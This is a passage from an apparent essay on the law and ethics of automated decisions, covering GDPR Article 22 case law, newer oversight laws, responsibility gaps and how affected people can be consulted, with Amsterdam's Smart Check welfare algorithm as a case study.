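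When the European Commission defended this idea in 1992, it worried that software's results look so objective that a human decision-maker may give them too much weight and abdicate responsibility. A rule limited to decisions made "solely" by software addresses that worry poorly, because it seems not to cover an official who takes part but defers to the software.

The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, carried the rule over as Article 22. It also added a third exception, for people who explicitly consent.

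### Article 22, clause by clause

Article 22(1) applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person judged.

Cancelling a contract or refusing a welfare benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble lists refusing an online credit application and recruiting without any human intervention as examples of "similarly significant" effects. An effect doesn't have to be very large to qualify, since the rules applied even to the €10-a-month phone contract in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*. But most online advertising doesn't qualify, according to the joint guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017.

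Those guidelines also explain "solely". A deployer can't escape Article 22 by inventing a role for a human. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. This excludes rubber-stamping, where a human routinely approves the machine's output.

Article 22(2) makes an exception if letting software decide alone is necessary for a contract with the person judged, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the guidelines, "necessary" is interpreted strictly, so a deployer that could use a less intrusive method can't rely on the contract exception. But an employer with an exceptionally large number of applications may, under the same guidelines, need software to produce a shortlist. The employers in the pymetrics data received about 2,400 applications per position, so they could have argued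 that they needed it.

Article 22(3) provides the right to human intervention and other safeguards under both the explicit consent and contract exceptions. In both cases, a human therefore comes in only after the decision, and only if the person judged asks. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards of its own, but Article 22 doesn't list them. Article 22(4) allows a solely automated decision to use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

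In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The article's opening words describe a right, but the court rejected the reading that a deployer may therefore automate freely until somebody objects. The ruling matters a great deal in practice because few people appeal.

### Token humans in court

The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) began when a lender refused a German woman a loan because the credit agency SCHUFA had given her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms, treating the rest as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

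On 7 December 2023 the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender made a decision, the woman would have to ask the lender to explain it. But the lender didn't know how SCHUFA's formula worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, said it had made no decision.

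Eight months earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had examined what the human reviewers did. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. It said that specialists in Kraków had looked into the cases, and in 2021 a lower court accepted this as enough. The appeal court disagreed, because Uber had not made clear what qualifications the reviewers had and the drivers had no chance to put their side to them. It concluded that Uber had not shown the reviewers' involvement to be much more than symbolic. In a parallel case against the ride company Ola, the court also applied Article 22 to fraud-probability scores and to earnings profiles that influenced which drivers got work. Article 22 can therefore cover automated decisions that don't end anyone's contract.

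The two approaches can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a bank clerk has plenty of time, understands a credit agency's score and is free to ignore it, but agrees with it in 98% of cases because it is usually right. By the Amsterdam court's standard, the bank's decision may well be human. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the agency has probably made an automated decision before the clerk opens the file. The customer can then demand an explanation from the agency, even though a competent person at the bank also considered her application.

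Regulators have since used Article 22 on a much larger scale. On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically between 2018 and 2022 and not telling drivers enough about it. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber deactivated accounts temporarily for suspected fraud or poor customer reviews, and permanently for persistently poor reviews. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, calls it the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR. Uber told the news agency that its policies include human reviews, and it has appealed. The authority says Uber has stopped the violations.

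### The law in December 2026

Several newer laws define the human's part differently from Article 22.

| Law | May software decide alone? | What must the human do? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only for a contract, under a law or with explicit consent | Usually, intervene if the person judged asks | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Yes, with safeguards, unless it uses sensitive data | Intervene if the person judged asks | 5 February 2026 |
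| EU Platform Work Directive | Not to suspend or close an account | Make the decision, and review it on request | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| California's SB 947 | Not to discipline or dismiss an employee | Corroborate the software's output | 1 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Article 14 does not settle this | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and similar uses |

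The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. A deployer no longer needs one of the three exceptions to let software make a significant decision. An employer could rely on its legitimate interests to reject applicants automatically, as long as it tells them about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The old restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data.

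This suits the many British employers that, according to the ICO, are probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, because they now need to provide safeguards rather than find an exception. The act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and requires deployers to consider how far profiling determined the result. It also lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, so a future government could decide whether a quick glance at a score is enough.

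The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), part of the Digital Omnibus package, would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which software may decide alone. More importantly, automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. A lender with 20 applications a day and two clerks free to review them would struggle today to show that automation is necessary. Under the proposal, it could automate every refusal, though applicants could still ask for human intervention afterwards.

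National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have accepted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council text that seemed to drop the new structure. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating position dated 22 June, keeps the wording about a right not to be subject to automated decisions. However, its preamble states that a deployer may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could make it. The preamble also states that the deployer should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but it doesn't include human decision-making in that comparison.

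Ministers did not adopt the June draft. Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Council agreed its position (document ST 14756/26) on 21 October, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* lists the main GDPR changes as those on pseudonymised data, biometric checks and AI training. The June draft remains the best guide to what the Council wants for Article 22, but the wording may have changed since.

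Parliament has not settled its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. In *Ranking* (2026), the campaign group noyb counted over 1,000 proposed amendments to the package's privacy rules. Negotiations between Parliament and the Council can begin only once Parliament has settled its position, so the existing Article 22 still applies in full.

Article 14 of the AI Act mostly binds the companies that build high-risk systems. They must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Deployers have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve individual decisions. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd,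 where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 22 of the GDPR still matters because an employer could meet Article 14 with a manager who can override the software but never does.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a separate part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Parliament approved the Omnibus in June (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)) and the Council adopted it on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026)). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

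The Platform Work Directive is stricter where it applies. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a platform worker's account. The directive also covers decisions that software merely supports. A worker can ask for an explanation of such a decision, talk to a competent contact person, and get written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect. If she requests a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. It must correct a decision that infringed her rights or, if that is no longer possible, compensate her.

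The directive also protects the people who oversee the software from being dismissed or disciplined for doing that job, including for overriding the software's decisions. These rights cover self-employed workers as well as employees. A worker whose country missed the December deadline generally won't be able to enforce the directive directly against a private platform, because a directive binds only governments until they turn it into national law.

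California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, covers decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) described it as the first such law in the United States. According to the final text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer can't rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the output, and the employer can't use it if the reviewer fails to corroborate it or finds it misleading.

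An earlier draft of the law, summarised in an analysis for the California Legislature, required the reviewer to investigate independently. The final law lets the reviewer use the data that produced the software's output. Suppose software flags a packer for slow work because its data didn't show that her machine was broken. A manager could open the same scan records, see that she was slow, and treat the output as corroborated. The law lists better evidence, such as witness interviews and work samples, but doesn't require any of it.

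The employer gives the employee a notice when it tells her the decision, which is too late for her to prevent it. In the notice, the employer must state that it relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the result, and must give her a person to contact. She can also ask for a description of her own data.

Earlier versions let workers sue for damages, but the legislature removed that right. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. Once they show that an employer used an automated system for such a decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps because the evidence is on the employer's computers. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation. If Amazon's roughly 300 dismissals in Baltimore had each broken such a law once, the penalties would have come to $150,000. Prosecutors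 who go to court can also seek punitive damages. Without that threat, a large employer might find it cheaper to pay the penalties than to investigate.

The law covers employees, not job applicants or independent contractors. It also excludes calculators and databases from its definition of an automated system, so an employer may argue that software which counts scans and compares them with a target is just a calculator.

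### Is anyone responsible?

A law can make a company pay without settling who was at fault. In "The responsibility gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is at fault for what a learning machine does. We usually hold people responsible only for what they could control, which means they must know roughly what will happen and be able to act differently. A programmer who writes every rule meets this condition. But if a machine changes its own behaviour as it learns, its maker and operator may be unable to predict what it will do. Blaming them would then be unfair, and it makes no sense to blame the machine. Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

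Others deny that there is a gap. Daniel Tigard, in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), points out that we hold people responsible in several ways. We can ask someone to explain herself or make amends even if she doesn't deserve much blame. A simpler reply is that using an unpredictable system is itself a choice. A company that lets such a system dismiss people can't excuse a bad dismissal by saying that the system was unpredictable.

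This reply works well for compensation and less well for blame. Suppose a company tested its software carefully and it still made an error that no reasonable test would have found. The company should compensate the worker, since it gained from the software and she didn't choose it. But perhaps nobody behaved badly, and she may reasonably want more than money.

In "Liable, but Not in Control?" (2019), Ben Wagner is concerned with people who carry responsibility without control. He uses "quasi-automation" for systems that include a human mainly as a rubber stamp. To tell whether a person has real influence, he would look at working conditions such as their time, training, access to information and power to change the result.

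"Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Investigators blamed the operators heavily, but a light on their control panel had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

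### One supervisor's signature

Suppose a warehouse supervisor gets a list of eight proposed dismissals every Friday. One is for a packer who worked at 60% of the expected rate for two weeks because her machine kept jamming. The supervisor's screen shows the packer's rate and the target, but not the jams. The supervisor can reject the proposal, but she would have to write an explanation, and her manager tracks how often she rejects one. She signs all eight in ten minutes.

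Under the GDPR, this dismissal is probably a solely automated decision, even though the supervisor signed it. She has the authority to change it, but she hasn't considered all the relevant data and has no time to. In California, the employer might comply with SB 947 simply by having her check the scan records before she signs.

This case hardly involves a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. Anyone who has worked in a warehouse knows that machines jam, so whoever chose a measure that ignores jams could have foreseen the mistake. The case would be closer to a gap if a learning system had picked her out because of a pattern nobody knew it used. Even then, somebody would have chosen to base dismissals on patterns that nobody could check.

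The supervisor's position fits Wagner's description of quasi-automation almost exactly. If the packer wins a claim for unfair dismissal, the company may point out that the supervisor signed the form and could have refused, which would make her a moral crumple zone. She bears some blame, because she could have asked the packer a question before dismissing her. But if the company disciplines the supervisor and leaves the measure, the screen and the ten minutes unchanged, the next supervisor will make the same mistake.

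Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a more exact test in "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018). They wrote mainly about weapons and self-driving cars, but their two conditions also apply to a dismissal. The first, called tracking, requires the whole system, including its people, to respond to the relevant moral reasons and facts. One can test this by changing a relevant fact and seeing whether the result changes. A jammed machine is a strong reason not to dismiss a packer, but here it made no difference, so the system failed the tracking condition.

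The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and appreciate that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. The supervisor knows that the packer may blame her, but she doesn't know that the rate includes time lost to jams. An engineer at the vendor may know what the rate includes, but not that this warehouse uses it to dismiss people. Neither knows enough alone, so the system fails this condition too, unless someone else at the company knows both things.

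Neither condition requires a signature. If the software automatically subtracted jams and other interruptions, and a director who understood it took responsibility for its results, the system might be under meaningful human control without a supervisor. Someone who follows Tasioulas would still object that the director had never considered this particular packer.

### Presence, influence or answerability

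The law could call a decision human because a person took part, because she influenced the result, or because she can answer for it.

Presence is the easiest to check, and it has some value because a packer who knows who signed at least has someone to telephone. But the supervisor was present, and the machine's mistake still went through uncorrected. If presence is enough, a deployer can meet its legal duty with a few minutes of someone's time.

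A test of influence fits the Commission's original worry better. The Court of Justice used a version of it when it asked whether lenders drew strongly on SCHUFA's score, and California did with the words "primarily relies". But influence is hard to prove. Suppose the software's proposals are right 95% of the time. A reviewer who approves everything would then differ from a perfect reviewer in only 5% of cases. In any 20 cases, there is about a 36% chance that the software made no mistakes, and then both reviewers would approve all 20. A court can't tell them apart from such a short record.

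A court would learn more by asking what the reviewer would have done if the facts had been different. An employer could answer by showing that its reviewers caught planted errors, or by producing records of the evidence they collected. Since a dismissed worker can't run such tests, the employer should have to prove that its reviewers affected its decisions, as Uber had to in Amsterdam.

A test of influence also makes deployers with more accurate software more likely to fall under the rules for automated decisions, because it is more sensible to follow an accurate score. This is less unfair than it looks, because if a score effectively determines whether someone gets a loan, she needs to know how it works and be able to correct her data, however good the score is on average.

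To be answerable for a decision, a reviewer must know the reasons that actually produced it, listen to the person judged and be able to change her mind. A careful supervisor who investigates and then agrees with the software has not altered the outcome, but she can answer for it. Such answerability seems closer to what people want from a human decision than influence alone. But a company may get her to write convincing reasons after the fact, or use her answerability to avoid its own. The Platform Work Directive partly guards against this by protecting overseers who override the software. The law should also keep the company liable for a wrongful dismissal whenever it didn't give its reviewer the time or information to prevent it.

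These tests suit different purposes. Whether Article 22's safeguards apply should depend on how strongly the software influenced the result, because a person refused a loan because of a score needs them whether or not a clerk was involved. Where the law requires a human decision, as it increasingly does for dismissals, it should also require that the person making the decision can answer for it. If the supervisor spent half an hour on each of the eight proposals, her Friday review would take four hours instead of ten minutes, but she could check the maintenance log and ask the packer what had happened before she signed.

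## Who should decide whether such a system is used at all?

A supervisor who checks the maintenance log may save one packer's job, but the same measure will put other packers on her list the following Friday. An appeal or a careful review can correct one result but can't change the target variable, the threshold or the decision to automate. Refusing consent, where possible, leaves all three in place for everyone else.

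An individual appeal can't resolve every complaint. For example, a welfare claimant may think her city should stop using software to look for fraud and use it to find people who are missing out on benefits, but a hearing about her own file couldn't decide that.

### What gives a deployer the right?

The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit people's part in decisions. His model is David Estlund's argument about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Even if some group reliably made better decisions than everyone else, Estlund thinks it would still need to justify its power in terms that other people could understand. Danaher applies this to software:

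1. Legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. So it threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if it improves the results.

Danaher thinks citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors a tax office's software uses to find likely evaders, not just know that it looks for them. He doesn't expect them to read code. He doesn't want to dismantle such systems, which may collect more tax and show less bias than officials, but he doubts that any single remedy would keep both these benefits and citizens' participation.

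*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes power illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. Robodebt supports this. Anyone who knew about its averaging could follow the arithmetic, but the scheme was still illegitimate because no law allowed it.

In "Power and AI" (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar starts from the power that someone has over others when they set up a system that decides who gets a loan or a benefit. The people it judges can ask what that power is for, how its holder uses it, and whether the holder is entitled to it. A good answer to one question doesn't answer the others. A welfare office could use an accurate model for a worthy purpose, give everyone reasons and a way to appeal, and still lack the authority to use it if a project team introduced it without asking anyone voters could remove. It is less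 clear what would give an employer that authority, since workers don't elect managers and job contracts seldom mention the software.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, argues against wider public participation in decisions about AI. He thinks it uses up resources in ways that create new injustices, overlaps with existing institutions, and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt the demand for it. He also denies that AI needs separate democratic approval. As Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, summarise his argument, participation takes enough resources to need a special reason, such as coercion, and AI is coercive only where the institution using it already was. He would rather make existing administration more democratic.

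Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that people can no longer opt out of AI when hospitals, banks and courts all rely on it, and that this is also a kind of coercion. They want representative groups with real power to be involved, not everybody. The two views differ less over a welfare office than it seems, because the office is coercive with or without software. Even on Himmelreich's view, then, a body with democratic authority should be in charge of it, and the practical question is whether that body gets to decide in time.

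### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began to design software that would pick out welfare applications for investigation. Investigators could demand bank records or visit applicants at home, and in more than half of cases they found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find wrongdoing in a higher share of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

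The team chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. Smart Check scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 were flagged. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, one employee would then check whether the flag made sense, another would investigate, and a third would decide.

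The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the plan, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met it twice more. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. By its figure, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the city would be scoring the personal data of 970 people in every 1,000 to find the other 30. However, caseworkers already read every application and, like the software, looked for mistakes as well as fraud, so the council's figure slightly overstates how intrusive the software was.

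The city removed variables the council had criticised, including age, and carried on.

The first tests of Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm went badly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model that show how much depends on the definition of fairness.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
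| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, among all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the last. City staff chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Their choice was defensible, but it was political.

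To reduce the bias, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. For non-Western applicants, it gave less weight to cases that had needed investigation and more weight to those that hadn't. For Western applicants, it did the reverse. In tests, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared.

In the spring and summer of 2023, the pilot ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. One likely reason is that the threshold for flagging was too low, since over half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applications. The city could have raised the threshold,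 but that wouldn't have explained the new bias.

The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account of the model. It reports that Smart Check seemed to produce fewer false positives and do better than the old method, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The model replaced the usual first check during the pilot, so the two were not compared side by side. The numbers were also small. If the pilot wrongly flagged 80 people, and as many women as men had applied, a 22% gap would mean about 44 women and 36 men, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

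In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The work had cost roughly €535,000.

### Asking before and after building

The Participation Council first saw the plan two years into the work. By then it could get variables removed, but the city no longer treated the aim as open to debate. The elected city council heard about the project in the month the pilot was due to begin. One of its members, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing councillors rather than asking them. Openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a crucial role in the outcome, but the city decided to stop 20 months after it was advised to, by which time it had the pilot's results. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have extended it despite the same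 objection.

Asking early would have raised a different question, about what the system should look for. That is much easier to change before anyone has spent two years building it. Advocates told the journalists that claimants' real problems were rising living costs, paperwork and distrust. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build software to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

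Asking only at the start has its own weakness, because nobody yet knows how the system will behave. The team's tests also showed that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Stopping Smart Check meant going back to those caseworkers, and Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that this was also a decision in favour of a process with its own biases. People choosing between software and officials need the error rates of both, which are usually available only after somebody has built and tested something. It therefore makes sense to ask about the aim before building the system and about the results before using it on anyone.

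Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. In the official notice, Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) said this was because an evaluation had found the arrangement wasn't working properly. The city would consult organisations that represent benefit recipients until it had a replacement.

### Who gets a say, and how much

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein described participation as a ladder. On the bottom rungs officials educate or manipulate citizens, in the middle they consult them without having to listen, and at the top citizens share or hold the power to decide. Maas and Moreno Inglés add that real control would include the option to refuse a system altogether, an option that organisers of participation often leave out.

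| What the group can do | Example |
|---|---|
| Hear about the decision | Amsterdam's city council before the pilot |
| Give advice that the deployer may reject | The Participation Council |
| Decide jointly with the deployer | A German works council, elected by employees, on monitoring technology |
| Withhold approval | Oakland's city council, on surveillance technology |

The people judged have the best claim to be heard, since they live with the mistakes and often know things the designers don't. Other people speak for them poorly. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports research in which people who don't receive benefits overestimated how far recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when rewarded for guessing correctly. Offering a right of appeal raised trust only slightly. But claimants have an interest in light checks, and taxpayers have a fair interest in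 stopping fraud, so giving either group the final word would be hard to justify.

Experts can find a faulty threshold or a biased training set, but they can't determine which row of the fairness table should be equal, because that depends on whether a needless home visit is worse than an unreliable flag.

That leaves elected bodies, which can weigh claimants' interests against taxpayers' and whose members can be voted out if they do it badly. But a majority can outvote the people a system monitors. In Detroit, residents of a mostly black city told the council that police facial recognition was racially biased. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) describes how the council treated the objection as one preference among several and renewed the contract in 2020. A law passed the next year requires a hearing and a council vote on new surveillance technology, but it exempts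 urgent circumstances, which the police define.

Oakland goes further. Its elected city council can approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. This process still depends on access to information. The commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to provide documents it asked for.

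A similar rule would have suited Smart Check. The Participation Council could have been allowed to delay the project until the city council had answered its objections and voted in public. Claimants could not have blocked every check on fraud this way, because the city council could still have voted to overrule them.

### Letting people's models vote

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried a more direct method in "WeBuildAI" (2019). They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors to organisations such as food pantries. Somebody has to choose which organisation gets each delivery, and choosing a nearby one may mean passing over a poorer neighbourhood.

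Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, local poverty and the time since their last delivery, and chose which should get the food. An algorithm learned a model of each person's preferences from these choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, then pick whichever of the two models represented them better.

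When a donation comes in, every model ranks the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda count combines the rankings. With three recipients, the one a model ranks first gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. In this invented example, the volunteer cares about distance and the pantry manager cares about poverty.

| | Pantry A | Pantry B | Pantry C |
|---|---|---|---|
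| Volunteer's model | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pantry manager's model | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Employee's model | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Pantry B wins because nobody ranks it last. The system puts forward the best-scoring recipients and leaves the choice to a member of staff.

Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and they came to see the process as fairer. When tested on records of past donations, the algorithm sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without making the drives longer. The work also exposed inconsistencies in how the staff had been allocating donations.

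The method suits a charity whose supporters mostly want the same thing. Only a small group took part, and the families who eat the food had no voting group of their own. Groups' votes can also be weighted unequally, and participants gave the charity's staff nearly half the total weight. That was easy to accept there, but in a fraud system the weights would be the main dispute, since claimants and investigators would each want more. The models voted on where food should go and could not vote against having an algorithm.

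### Collective rights at work

German employees can come closer to that. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technology designed to monitor behaviour or performance, and the courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A works council could therefore refuse a scan counter until the employer agreed to subtract the time lost to jams. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides, and it can approve the system over the works council's objections.

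The law also requires the council's consent to guidelines for selecting recruits, including guidelines that AI helped to write, which gives applicants some indirect protection. At one German telecoms company, the works council got management to promise to consult it before buying new technology and to disclose digital plans two years ahead.

All this depends on having a works council, which fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces has, although most large ones do. It also depends on the employer being able to monitor staff. In 2024 a Hamburg court refused to let a works council stop staff from using ChatGPT through their own private accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there.

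The EU's Platform Work Directive gives individual workers a right to have decisions reviewed. It also requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before they introduce automated monitoring or decision-making systems or change them substantially. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for one. Platforms must also involve the representatives in an evaluation of the systems' effects at least every two years. But platforms don't need the representatives' agreement, and these consultation rights only cover people in an employment relationship, which excludes genuinely self-employed couriers.

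The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act for ordinary workplaces. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wants it to include binding rules on algorithmic management. The Commission listed the subject among five priorities in its second round of consultation with unions and employers, which ran from July to 28 September 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, the Commission was expected to publish a proposal in the last quarter of the year and had not confirmed whether it would be one law or several. Parliament and national governments would still need to approve a proposal, so as of December 2026 the Act gives workers no rights.

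The best evidence that consultation can work without ruining the business case comes from the OECD's experiment in three German manufacturing firms. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, by Milanez, describes how workers tried a simulated management system whose settings affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed the design and agreed on a version that they believed would keep the productivity gains and make the jobs better. This was their judgement about a simulation, and nobody has shown that output held up on a real production line. German firms are also used to negotiating with works councils, so agreement might be harder to reach in an American warehouse.

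### Cost, delay and staged consultation

Employers object that consultation takes time. Vendors update software constantly, and if every change needed talks, a firm might keep an outdated version to avoid the talks. BusinessEurope, which represents employers, argues that the GDPR and the AI Act already regulate these tools and that another law would add cost. Delay can also hurt the people judged. If a better bail tool would spare 20 people a week from needless jail, about 520 people would be jailed needlessly during a six-month consultation.

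These are good reasons to limit what needs consultation and how long it can last. A firm shouldn't have to negotiate over a bug fix, but it should have to negotiate over a new target variable or a threshold that puts people out of work. A fixed deadline and a neutral board to break deadlock, as in Germany, would prevent either side from winning by stalling. The cost of consultation is also a weaker objection than it looks when a project fails. Amsterdam held three meetings with the Participation Council and spent over half a million euros on the system the council had told it to drop.

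More worryingly, deployers may consult people to win approval for a decision they have already made. In the OECD's survey of employers, 63% of firms said they consulted workers about algorithmic management tools, but TUAC notes that those consulted were mostly managers. In Allegheny County, officials pointed to six meetings about the child welfare tool as evidence of community engagement. The records Pandey and Saxena examined name service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge as outside participants, but not the families the tool scores.

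Pandey and Saxena think this is built into the way institutions record participation. An official can log a request to delete a variable and later report that the team acted on it, but has nowhere to record the view that the system shouldn't exist. Their theory is hard to test, since they count even Oakland's stronger rules as a version of the same trap. It also doesn't quite fit Amsterdam, where the demand to stop is clearly recorded. Even so, the city followed the advice that improved its model and rejected the advice to end it.

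*Power to the People?* (2022) warns that participation organised by companies can't replace democratic politics, especially where the law is coercive. A deployer can at least make its consultation harder to fake by announcing in advance what would make it abandon the system. Amsterdam did this for one issue, making its project conditional on preventing discrimination. When the pilot's results were unclear, the alderman ended the project, although staff wanted another 12 months to improve the model.
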